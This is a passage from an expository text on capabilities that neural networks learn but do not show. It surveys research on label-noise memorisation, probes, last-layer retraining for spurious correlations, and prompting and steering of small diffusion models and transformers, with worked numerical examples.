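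Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, used this method on addition modulo 97. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on half of the 9,409 possible pairs, after replacing 35% of the training labels with random numbers. Without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both its training labels, including the wrong ones, and the unseen pairs. They call this phase "coexistence".

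Test accuracy is already high in this phase, so nothing masks the rule on test pairs. The rule is masked only on the 1,650 corrupted training pairs, where the network outputs the wrong number it has memorised. An experiment on this network can therefore uncover a masked answer only on those pairs.

### Sorting neurons by how periodic they are

In the trigonometric algorithm of the previous section, a neuron's weights follow a wave, whereas a memorised table has no regular pattern. Doshi and colleagues used this difference to sort the neurons, with a measure from physics called the inverse participation ratio (IPR). Each neuron has three weight vectors, one for each input number and one for the answer, and each vector has 97 entries. A Fourier transform rewrites a vector as 97 coefficients *c_j*, one for each frequency, and

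IPR = Σ |*c_j*|⁴ / (Σ |*c_j*|²)².

The fourth powers give extra weight to large coefficients, so the ratio is high when a few frequencies dominate and low when all contribute equally.

Suppose a neuron's weight for the number *i* is cos(2π · 14*i*/97), a perfect wave. Only two coefficients differ from zero, those for frequency 14 and its mirror image 83, and they have equal size. Setting that size to 1 gives

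IPR = (1 + 1) / (1 + 1)² = 0.5.

(Counting the mirror pair as a single frequency would give 1.) Now suppose that the neuron responds to one number and ignores the other 96. Its spectrum is flat, meaning that all 97 coefficients have the same size, and

IPR = 97 / 97² ≈ 0.01.

Random weights typically give about 0.02. A neuron's score is the average over its three vectors. In the coexistence phase, the scores formed two separate groups, one high and one low.

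Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring in one experiment and the highest-scoring in the other.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy on test pairs | Accuracy on correctly labelled training pairs | Reproduction of wrong training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Lowest IPR first | stays high | stays high | falls steadily |
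| Highest IPR first | falls | falls | stays high |

Each experiment serves as a control for the other. Removing the periodic neurons did not make the network forget its wrong labels, so not just any damage has that effect. The network could also have memorised the correctly labelled training pairs, but removing the periodic neurons lowered its accuracy on them, so it had mostly been adding those pairs rather than recalling their answers.

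The fall in the last column shows that the network stopped giving the stored wrong answers. It probably gave the true sums instead, since without the memorising neurons it should process a corrupted pair much like a test pair, but the column doesn't show this directly. Training with strong weight decay gives more direct evidence. The resulting network had 100% test accuracy but only about 65% training accuracy, because it gave the true sums on the corrupted pairs. Almost all of its neurons had become periodic. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output by a learned factor, could produce the same accuracies, but the low-IPR neurons remained and the network learned smaller factors for them.

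The IPR contains no information about any particular sum, so selecting neurons by it cannot give the network the answers. But like restricted and excluded loss, it works only if the experimenter already knows to look for waves.

### A rule masked on test questions as well

With heavier corruption or less training data, Doshi and colleagues' networks fitted all their training labels but scored at chance on test pairs. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, show that in a similar case the rule can be present but masked, even though such scores suggest it is absent. They trained networks on half of the pairs for addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. A network can still find the rule in such data because the errors are spread across many wrong answers. When 80% of the labels are wrong, the true answer gets 20% of the labels on average,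 and each of the 112 wrong answers gets about 0.7%.

Liu and Lu filtered the weights of the trained network. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights, kept that frequency in all three of the neuron's weight vectors and deleted the rest. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy. A second network, built from the deleted frequencies, still reproduced most of the wrong labels but contributed little on test pairs.

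Turning every neuron into a clean wave might seem to build the rule into the network. But waves alone don't add. A neuron helps to produce the right sum only if the starting points of its waves, their phases, fit together so that

φ_a + φ_b = φ_c,

where φ_a and φ_b belong to the two inputs and φ_c to the answer. The filter leaves the phases as training set them. Liu and Lu checked them in a network trained with 30% wrong labels and found that they approximately satisfied this equation. In networks trained on subtraction, they satisfied φ_a − φ_b ≈ φ_c instead. The filter therefore seems to have revealed a rule that the network had learned.

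Removing whole neurons improved test accuracy far less than the filter did. Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by IPR, or by the largest effect each could have on the output, and kept whichever top-ranked group did best on a separate set of correctly labelled pairs. Filtering the selected group raised accuracy further, but it still fell well short of filtering the whole network. The rule was evidently spread over many neurons that also stored wrong answers. The neat division that Doshi and colleagues found may depend on their network and level of corruption. An evaluator who could only delete neurons would have badly underestimated what Liu and Lu's networks had learned.

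### Image classifiers that score below their own probes

There is no known formula for classifying images, so an image classifier has no known frequencies to filter. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, used probes instead. They trained several kinds of network on standard image datasets, including handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Before training, they replaced between 20% and 100% of the labels with random classes. Some replacements match the original label by chance, so with ten classes, replacing 80% of the labels makes 72% of them wrong.

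Their main probe works on one layer at a time. For each class, it takes the activations of all training images with that label, whether the label is right or wrong, and finds the subspace that captures 99% of their variance. (A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin.) The probe assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's activation. For example, suppose class A's subspace is the horizontal axis, class B's is the vertical axis, and a new image's activation is (3, 4). The activation has length 5 and its projections onto the axes have lengths 3 and 4, so the cosines of the angles are 0.6 and 0.8. The angles are therefore about 53° and 37°, and the probe chooses B.

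The probe learns from the same corrupted labels as the network, but it was often much more accurate than the network on correctly labelled test images. The table gives the network's accuracy first, then the probe's accuracy at its best layer.

| Network and images | 20% of labels replaced | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 87.4 → 96.9 | 73.3 → 96.5 | 54.2 → 94.8 | 32.1 → 83.4 |
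| Convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 77.7 → 83.6 | 61.4 → 81.9 | 43.3 → 80.0 | 25.6 → 73.9 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.4 → 38.0 | 20.5 → 31.4 | 9.6 → 15.9 | 3.4 → 5.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67.4 → 67.1 | 51.5 → 62.0 | 34.5 → 57.7 | 20.0 → 43.9 |

The one exception is ResNet-18 trained with 20% of its labels replaced, where the probe did not beat the network at any layer. Ketha and Ramaswamy express the gains as percentages of the network's accuracy, which can make a small gain look large. For example, AlexNet's 45% improvement at the highest level of corruption in the table is a rise in accuracy from 3.4% to 5.0%. They chose the best layer by its accuracy on the test images, which favours the probe slightly but can't explain gains of 50 percentage points.

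### How much the probe supplies

A probe can beat a network because it is worse at memorising. The simplest probe that Ketha and Ramaswamy tried, with broadly similar accuracy, compares an image's activation with the average activation for each label. Let μ_c be the average for images that truly belong to class *c*. With ten equally large classes and 80% of the labels replaced, the images labelled *c* are 28% true members and 8% members of each other class. Their average is

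*m_c* = 0.28 μ_c + 0.08 Σ_{k≠c} μ_k = 0.20 μ_c + 0.08 Σ_k μ_k.

The last sum runs over all the classes, so it is the same for every label. The remaining term is a shrunken copy of the true average, so the probe can classify well even though most of its labels are wrong. This calculation ignores any change in the activations caused by memorising the labels. The probe has only one vector per class and cannot store exceptions, whereas the network has enough weights to store tens of thousands. Some of the gap in the table must therefore come from the probe's resistance to wrong labels, which the network lacks.

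The untrained networks give a baseline for this effect. The probe did better on trained networks than on untrained ones when few labels were wrong, but when 80% of labels were replaced, it did better on the untrained network in three cases, including the fully connected network on MNIST. That network showed the largest gain in the table, from 32.1% to 83.4%, but since the probe did even better without training, the gain alone is not evidence that training had left a hidden ability in the network.

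The network's behaviour earlier in training is better evidence. Even with 80% of the labels replaced, the same kind of network scored over 90% on test images before it memorised the wrong labels, so it had certainly learned to recognise digits. It is unclear how much of the later drop to 32.1% came from masking and how much from damage to the ability.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) tracked the probe's accuracy and the network's own accuracy through training. In most networks, the two rose together to an early peak. As the network then memorised the wrong labels, its own accuracy fell a long way, while the probe's accuracy at the best layers usually fell less and levelled off. This order is the reverse of grokking, since the general solution appears first and memorised answers override it later. The drop in the probe's accuracy, though smaller, suggests that the activations also lost some useful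 information, so the ability was probably partly destroyed as well as masked.

The subspace probe has another limitation as evidence about the network. If *p*₁, …, *p_n* are perpendicular unit vectors that span a class's subspace, choosing the smallest angle is equivalent to choosing the class with the largest value of

(*x* · *p*₁)² + … + (*x* · *p_n*)².

This involves squares of the activations *x*, but the network's final layer can only form weighted sums. A high probe score might therefore depend on a calculation that the final layer cannot perform.

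To test this, Ketha and Ramaswamy built a linear probe called VeLPIC, with one vector per class. Each vector is the main direction of its class's activations from the origin, with the sign chosen so that it points towards their average. The probe projects an image's activation onto each vector and picks the class with the largest projection. It often beat the subspace probe, especially with many wrong labels. It also did better on trained networks than on untrained ones in every case except AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet with 80% of labels replaced. For the MNIST network, this is much stronger evidence that the network had learned something useful in training.

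In ResNet-18, by contrast, the subspace probe worked best on two early layers, where the linear probe did much worse. These layers have 16,384 activations each, and the subspace probe's accuracy on the first of them hardly changed during training. With many wrong labels, the subspace probe was more accurate on these layers before the network was trained than the network itself ever was. Much of ResNet-18's gain in the table therefore seems to come from applying a flexible probe to a very large layer.

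How a probe learns also affects how much hidden ability it finds. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained a standard logistic-regression probe to fit the corrupted labels. In most of the networks, its accuracy on at least one or two layers rose and fell with the network's own. They suggest that fitting the wrong labels harms this probe in the same way as it harms the network. A researcher who used only logistic regression might have found little hidden ability in the same activations.

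In another experiment, Ketha and Ramaswamy gave the subspace probe the true training labels. The probe then reached 95% accuracy on MNIST using a network that had trained on entirely random labels and itself performed at chance. They take such results as evidence of a latent ability to generalise.

The true labels contributed more to the result, because random labels could not have taught the network which digit was which. The network's features separated different digits, and the experimenters used the true labels to match those features to the right digits.

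### Moving the probe's accuracy into the network

The linear probe made a direct repair possible. An image classifier's last step multiplies the activations *h* of its final hidden layer by one weight vector per class. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced these weight vectors with the linear probe's class vectors *v_c* and set the biases (constants added to the logits) to zero, so that

logit for class *c* = *v_c* · *h*.

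The edited network gives the same answers as the probe on that layer. In most cases, making the edit in the later part of training raised test accuracy without any further training. ResNet-18 was again the exception, and the edit made it worse when few labels were wrong. None of the probes on its later layers had beaten the network, so there was no extra accuracy to transfer.

The edit shows that an ordinary final layer can use the information, and that the corrupted training labels are enough to find suitable weights for it. It doesn't show that the original network already had a pathway to the right answer, because the edit replaced the weights that turn activations into answers. The result is best described as a repair that reuses nearly all of the original network.

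Ketha and Ramaswamy made the edit at epoch 40 and then trained for 60 more epochs on the same corrupted labels. Test accuracy often declined again, though usually not as far as in networks without the edit. The fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with 80% of labels replaced ended up worse than it would have without the edit.

A probe may also classify new images correctly but not those whose wrong labels the network has memorised. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) used the subspace probe to relabel the training images. For the MNIST network with 80% of labels replaced, the probe at the chosen layer corrected only 7.75% of the wrong labels, though it was over 80% accurate on test images. For a convolutional network trained on the same digits, it corrected 72%.

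This result can depend on which layer is probed. With 40% of labels replaced, the probe recovered the true class of over 90% of all training images from a middle layer of the fully connected MNIST network. Only about 64% of the labels were correct, so the probe must have identified most of the mislabelled images too. The middle layer still encoded the true digit for images where the network output the memorised label.

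### Memorised answers that depend on the rule

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examined mislabelled training items more closely in small transformers. One task was ordinary addition of two four-digit numbers, and 5% of the 40,000 training sums had wrong answers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the matching digit of the true sum, so no partly correct addition could produce it. The other task combined two facts, like the earlier questions about Barack's wife, but with invented people. For example, Drew is Adam's mentor and has a crush on Helen, so the crush of Adam's mentor is Helen.

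The addition model learned the addition rule before the wrong labels. By step 4,000 it gave the true first digit on nearly all the mislabelled training sums, although it had never been trained on those answers. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong labels, and by the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them while remaining almost perfect on new sums. Liu and Lu, however, found that their networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones at the start of training.

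Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to the mislabelled sums and found that the finished model still contained the true answer. One layer before the end, the lens gave the true first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10%. After the final layer, it gave the true digit about 0% of the time and the memorised digit about 100%. They found the same shift in a larger model that they trained from scratch with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture.

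A simple prompt also exposed the ability. When Du and colleagues added the correct first digit to the prompt for a mislabelled sum, the model completed the rest of the true answer almost perfectly. It had to produce the other three digits itself, and all three were wrong in its training label for that sum. This is good evidence of a masked capability, and obtaining it required no change to the model.

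These results are consistent with two pathways that compete at the output, but Du and colleagues also found that the memorising pathway used parts of the general one. They estimated which connections in the model mattered for each kind of answer, and the connections for general answers were largely a subset of those for memorised answers.

The two-fact task allowed a more direct test. The model has to identify Drew to work out the right answer about Adam, but it could in principle recite a memorised wrong answer by linking the whole question to a name, without identifying Drew. Du and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes to identify the linking person and erased the directions the probes used, until a new probe scored below 10%. As controls, they erased a random direction and the average direction for linking people. Erasing the information about the linking person harmed correct answers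 to new questions most, but it also substantially lowered the probability of the memorised wrong answers.

The two-pathway example can show why this matters. Suppose again that the general pathway adds 3 to the right answer's logit and the memorising pathway adds 4 to the wrong one's. If they are independent, removing the general pathway leaves the wrong answer with probability

*e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + *e*⁰) ≈ 0.98.

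If the memorising pathway needs an intermediate result from the general pathway, removing the general pathway disables both, and the probability of the wrong answer falls to 0.50. Removing only the memorising pathway gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, whether or not that dependence exists. Because the dependence is one-way, it may be possible to remove the memorised answers without losing the rule, but not to remove the rule without losing some memorised answers. In Du and colleagues' models the dependence was only partial, and memorised answers often survived damage that badly harmed the general computation.

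A search for a masking mechanism can therefore go wrong if it only ranks components by how much the memorised answers depend on them. That ranking will also pick out components of the rule, and deleting all the selected components could destroy the capability the search was meant to uncover. To be useful, the search also has to measure the effect on general answers.

### Removing the exceptions and keeping the rule

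Du and colleagues found that the addition model memorised wrong labels mostly through small changes to neurons that already helped with addition. For example, one neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The true sum of 3536 and 4028 is 7564, but the training label was 6108. After the model memorised this label, the neuron's activation on the pair fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its broad pattern on other sums stayed much the same. Deleting the neuron would remove this exception, but also the neuron's useful contribution to thousands of other sums.

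Activation patching could undo such changes without deleting anything. Du and colleagues ran the finished model but replaced the activations of its MLP neurons, one layer at a time, with those from a snapshot taken before memorisation. In the higher layers, this sharply reduced the memorised answers and only slightly affected new sums. The inserted activations came from a model that already gave the right answers, so the logit lens and the one-digit prompt are better evidence that the finished model could still add. An evaluator may also lack a snapshot from the right point in training.

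Developers could instead try to keep memorisation separate from the start. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an attempt to do this in language models. Text that was repeated in the training data could update only one set of MLP neurons, and all other text could update only another set. The resulting model performed worse than an ordinary one even before any neurons were removed. As training went on, removing the memorisation neurons also increasingly harmed its predictions on new text, because the rest of the model had come to depend on them.

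## Image models that have learned more than they show

A network can also give wrong answers after training on correct labels, if the training images contain an easier clue than the one it is supposed to use. Researchers call the easier clue a spurious feature and the intended one a core feature. The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training set 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, water or land.

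| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these images right, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, which would be zero for this classifier.

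Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks that rely on the background have also learned to recognise the birds. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier that had already learned general visual features from the labelled photographs in ImageNet, and trained copies of it on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They then tested each copy on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

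| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. It did very badly on such images, but with the background removed it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. This is strong evidence of a masked capability, because the test involves no further training and uses the network's own last layer, so the whole pathway from bird to answer must already work.

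Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the shortcut. When bird and background always matched in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. Networks therefore do not always rely more on the background than on the bird. They also found that, in a network trained on the usual task, the logits for a complete image were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, so a simple model of two pathways that add at the output is nearly accurate here.

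### Why a new last layer helps

ResNet-50's last layer receives 2,048 numbers, or features, for each image and combines them in a weighted sum. Suppose there were only two features, one for the bird and one for the background, each equal to 1 for "water" and −1 for "land". Suppose also that the bird feature is right 90% of the time, the background matches the bird 95% of the time, the errors are independent and both kinds of bird are equally common. The weights that minimise the prediction loss are then

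bird: ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.20

background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94.

For a waterbird on land, the bird feature correctly contributes 2.20, but the background contributes −2.94, so the sum is −0.74 and the network classifies the image as "landbird".

In a balanced set of images, where the background matches the bird only half the time, the best weight for the background is ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0. The sum for the same image becomes 2.20, which gives the right answer without any change to the bird feature. Accuracy on mismatched images rises from 0% to 90%. On images with the same mix as the original training set, accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, because the background was a useful clue there.

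Kirichenko and colleagues turned this into a method called deep feature reweighting. They train the network as usual, then replace its last layer with one fitted by logistic regression, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. They fit the new layer on a set with equal numbers of images from each group. For Waterbirds, this took about 500 images that the network had not trained on, each labelled with both the bird and the background. With 2,048 features and 500 images, the new layer could easily fit chance patterns in the sample, so the method penalises non-zero weights and averages ten layers fitted to different balanced samples.

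Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are 1% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the Waterbirds experiment in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and reported results for all four groups.

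| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |

Both mismatched groups improved and both matched groups got slightly worse, as one would expect if the new layer gave less weight to the background.

### What the balanced images supply

The 500 labelled images might have taught the new layer to recognise waterbirds, in which case the method would have supplied the capability rather than revealed it. In one control that bears on this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a whole network from random weights on the balanced images alone. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.6%, so the images were far from sufficient by themselves. They also fitted new last layers to networks that had been trained differently.

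| Training before the new last layer | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

A network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% once it had a new last layer. Most of the 92.9% after retraining can therefore come from general visual features and the balanced images, so that score is weaker evidence than it looks. The grey-background test is better evidence because it uses the network's existing last layer. On CelebA, training on the faces contributed much more to the score after retraining.

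A stricter control used images called Dominoes. Each has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a picture that is harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The label depends on the bottom picture, but the digit usually matches the label. The networks started from random weights, so no earlier training could have taught them about the pictures. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%.

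For comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues trained other networks on the digits alone and then fitted a new last layer using complete images. Although these networks had never trained on the bottom pictures, the new layer still distinguished 7s from 9s with 92.5% accuracy, coats from dresses with 92.1% and cars from trucks with 61.4%. Features learned for one task can be useful for another, much as probes could extract some information from the untrained networks in the previous section.

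When the digit matched 95% or 99% of the time, new last layers did better on the original networks than on the digit-only ones for all three kinds of picture, so the original networks had learned something about the bottom half. When the digit always matched, only the 7s and 9s showed a clear advantage, 99% against 92%. For coats and dresses, the new layer still scored highly, but no better than on a network that had never been trained on clothes, so its score is not evidence of a masked capability.

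The balanced images certainly provide information that the background is unreliable. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer helped even on held-out images as unbalanced as the training set, which suggested that no information about groups was needed. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority images separately in the training and retraining sets, from 1 in 20 to equal numbers, and kept the amount of data constant. Retraining tended to help only if the retraining set was more balanced than the training set. At a given ratio, it gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the entire network at that ratio. They trace the earlier gains to procedures that balanced the groups indirectly, for instance by giving extra weight to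 images the first network got wrong.

So an evaluator who doesn't know the shortcut, and has no data in which it fails, should not expect a new last layer to expose much. But teaching a model to ignore the background is different from teaching it what a waterbird looks like. Some repairs appear to work with even less instruction. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* describes an edit to a Waterbirds classifier that used ten cleaned images and substantially reduced its reliance on backgrounds. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) describes a method that neutralises the spurious feature directly and achieved higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than any method it was compared with. Ten images are unlikely to teach a network much about birds, and neutralising a feature is closer to ablation than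 to training.

### Features that a last layer cannot separate

A new last layer can only change the weight of each whole feature, so if one feature responds to both the bird and the background, the layer has to keep both or lose both. Le and colleagues found such mixed features in a network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the training images, coloured patches stuck to the skin appeared only beside benign lesions. Some features responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one, and retraining kept some of these features.

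The accuracies from that experiment also show why worst-group accuracy can mislead.

| Lesion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

For lesions without a patch, the average of the two accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The new layer mostly answered "malignant" more often, which is a change of threshold and not a newly exposed ability. For lesions with a patch, the average rose from 82.5% to 97.2%, so there the network did become better at telling the two kinds apart. (Le and colleagues made the malignant images with patches by adding patches artificially, since no real ones existed.)

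*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) traces much of the mixing to global average pooling. Before its last layer, a typical image network has a grid of activations for each feature, with one activation for each region of the image. Pooling replaces each grid with its average. Suppose a grid has four regions, and the feature's activation is 8 where there is a truck at the bottom of the image or a digit at the top, and 0 elsewhere. An image with only the truck and an image with only the digit both average 2, so the last layer receives the same value for this feature in both cases.

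They measured the effect on Dominoes images by swapping one half of an image for the same half of another and recording how much the output changed. If *E*_core is the change from swapping the object and *E*_spurious the change from swapping the digit, the object's share of the influence is

*E*_core / (*E*_core + *E*_spurious),

averaged over many images. The share was 69.9% in an ordinary network and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. Chew and Wang then replaced the pooling step with an attention module, which learns to give some regions more weight than others, and trained it together with a new last layer on balanced images. The share rose to 95.2%, almost the same as the 95.6% in a network trained without the shortcut. Before pooling, individual regions usually responded to either the object or the digit, so the network had kept the two apart up to that point. The attention module is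 new machinery, however, and the original network had no way of making the same selection.

Retraining the last layer also has a limited effect on some shortcuts in large classifiers. ImageNet classifiers often classify an object by its texture when its texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of one on images with altered textures, and the share of its decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on such images produced a share of 81.4%. The original features may lack the additional information about shape, or they may contain it in a form that a last layer can't use.

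*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a network at first learns a strong and frequent spurious feature faster than the core feature. A snapshot from early in training may therefore contain no core feature to expose.

### Small blue circles

An image generator can also fail when it is able to draw what the user wants but an ordinary request does not make it do so. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* using small diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image is left. The models also receive a description of the wanted image, which in this study was a short list of numbers for colour and size instead of a sentence.

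Each training image contained one circle, which was red or blue and large or small. Park and colleagues treat colour and size as the two axes of a concept space, with the four kinds of circle at the corners of a square. They trained the models on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and held out small blue ones. To produce a small blue circle, a model has to vary colour and size independently. A separate classifier judged the colour and size of every generated circle.

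Park and colleagues also used the concept space to follow training. At regular intervals, they asked the model for a small blue circle and plotted the results in the square. The path depended on what they call concept signal, which is how much an image changes when a concept changes. If the size difference was large and the two colours were similar, the first results were small red circles, as if the model had matched the request to the most similar kind it had been trained on. Later the path turned sharply towards small blue. They suspected that by the time of this turn the model could already control colour and size separately, even though ordinary requests still gave the wrong colour.

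To test this, they took snapshots from throughout training and asked for small blue circles in three ways.

An ordinary prompt used the same values as in training. In a typical setting, red was (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), where the numbers are the amounts of red, green and blue light. Overprompting changed only the input, using a more extreme blue, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).

The third way, a linear latent intervention, is a form of steering. A small embedding module inside the model first turns the description into a vector *h*. Park and colleagues changed this vector to

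*h*′ = *h* + α*h*_blue − β*h*_large,

where *h*_blue is the part of *h* that lies along the direction for a very strong blue, and *h*_large is the corresponding part for large size. The numbers α and β set the strength of the two changes.

| Way of asking | What changes | When it begins to work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | nothing | about 8,000 training steps in some runs, never in others |
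| Linear latent intervention | the embedded description | about 6,000 steps in all five runs |
| Overprompting | the colour values in the request | about 6,000 steps in all five runs |

In the runs where ordinary prompts never worked, an evaluator who used only those prompts would have concluded that the model could not draw small blue circles.

Park and colleagues then tested which part of the model was failing. They put the embedding module from the end of training into earlier snapshots and left the part that draws the image unchanged. In some runs, the patched snapshots responded correctly to ordinary prompts from about the time that the other two methods began to work. The drawing part must have been ready by then, while the embedding module still failed to pass on the request clearly. In other runs the patch did not help so early, so this explanation does not hold in general.

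This differs from the Waterbirds case, where removing the background was enough to get the right answer. The early preference for small red circles may involve some competition, but the experiment's results can be explained without a rival mechanism that overrides the correct one. The connection between the prompt and the mechanism that draws the requested image may be too weak. If so, there is no rival mechanism to ablate, and the capability is better described as present but unreachable by ordinary prompts.

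The same gap appeared when Park and colleagues trained a model on face photographs from CelebA without any pictures of women in hats. Latent interventions began to produce such pictures after about 500,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still did not after 2 million. In another test, the models learned from coloured triangles and circles, and the word "red" was missing from half the descriptions of red triangles. Overprompting for a blue triangle worked in all five runs after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of those runs after 2,000.

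### What an added direction supplies

Adding more blue to a request for a blue circle probably doesn't give the model the answer. The best evidence is that the same additions failed before about step 6,000. If they could produce small blue circles by themselves, they should have worked on earlier snapshots too. The blue direction also came from the model's own embedding module, not from pictures of small blue circles. Classifier-free guidance, a method that makes the description count for more at each step of the drawing, also helped only after the turn in the path.

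The comparison somewhat favours the special methods. For overprompting, Park and colleagues tried five shades and reported the best result. One of the five was the ordinary prompt, so overprompting could hardly do worse than the ordinary prompt. For the latent intervention, they tried four values each of α and β. Trying several settings can make a method look better than it is, but it cannot easily explain why every setting failed early on and why success came at nearly the same step in all five runs.

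They also claim that the capability appears suddenly inside the model, unlike the circuit for modular addition, which grows gradually. This claim is less certain because they measured the capability by accuracy, which can jump while the mechanism behind it grows slowly, as in the two-pathway example.

In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) steered models that drew two coloured shapes, one partly behind the other. To steer a model towards a red triangle behind a green square, they kept its weights fixed and fitted a vector to pictures of exactly that arrangement. The vector could therefore carry information about the target that the model lacked.

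In one test, the training images showed squares behind other shapes but never in front. Ordinary prompts could not produce an image with a square in front, but steering through the embedded prompt, using a vector fitted to such images, succeeded more than half the time. The model may have been able to move a familiar shape to a new position, or the vector may have supplied part of the result. This is weaker evidence of a hidden capability than Park and colleagues' result, because their blue direction did not come from target images.

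The fitted vectors still depended on what the models had learned, so they were not simply supplying the picture themselves. As Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues reduced the share of training images containing a concept, the success of both prompting and steering declined slowly until the share reached about 1%, then much faster. Incomplete captions did even more harm. When captions specified fewer than two of the four properties (the colour and shape of each object), steering produced the full target less than 30% of the time on average, even though the vector had been fitted to pictures that showed all four.

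## Small transformers: learning from the prompt against recall from the weights

A language model can get an answer from its prompt or from its weights. If a prompt explains that a "blicket" is a kind of spoon and then asks what a blicket is for, the model has to use the prompt, because the word was not in its training data. This is in-context learning (ICL), which involves no change to the model's weights. If the prompt asks for the capital of France, the model can use an association stored in its weights during training. This is called in-weights learning (IWL). When the prompt and the weights point to different answers, either mechanism can mask the other.

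In ordinary text, learning from the prompt and recall from the weights usually give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one produced it. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) describes a task that can separate them. The task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A prompt contains eight images, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the transformer has to predict. Every character keeps the same label throughout training.

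In some prompts, which Chan and colleagues call bursty, three of the eight images show the same character as the query. Three others show a second character, so the network can't succeed by giving the most common label. The network can solve a bursty prompt by copying the label beside a matching image or by recalling the character's label from training. In the remaining prompts, the eight images are chosen at random, so there is rarely a matching image whose label the network can copy.

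The test for in-context learning (ICL) uses two characters that never appeared in training and randomly labels them 0 and 1, so the model can get the answer only from the prompt, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. The test for in-weights learning (IWL) uses characters and labels from training, but the query's character is not among the eight images in the prompt, so the model has to recall its label from the weights.

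### Which data favour which mechanism

ICL became stronger when Chan and colleagues raised the share of bursty prompts or the number of characters, which they increased from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. It also became stronger when a character could have different labels in different prompts, and when the drawings of each character varied more. The effect of variation surprised them because variation makes the task harder. But most of these changes hurt recall more than they hurt copying, and no network in these experiments was good at both.

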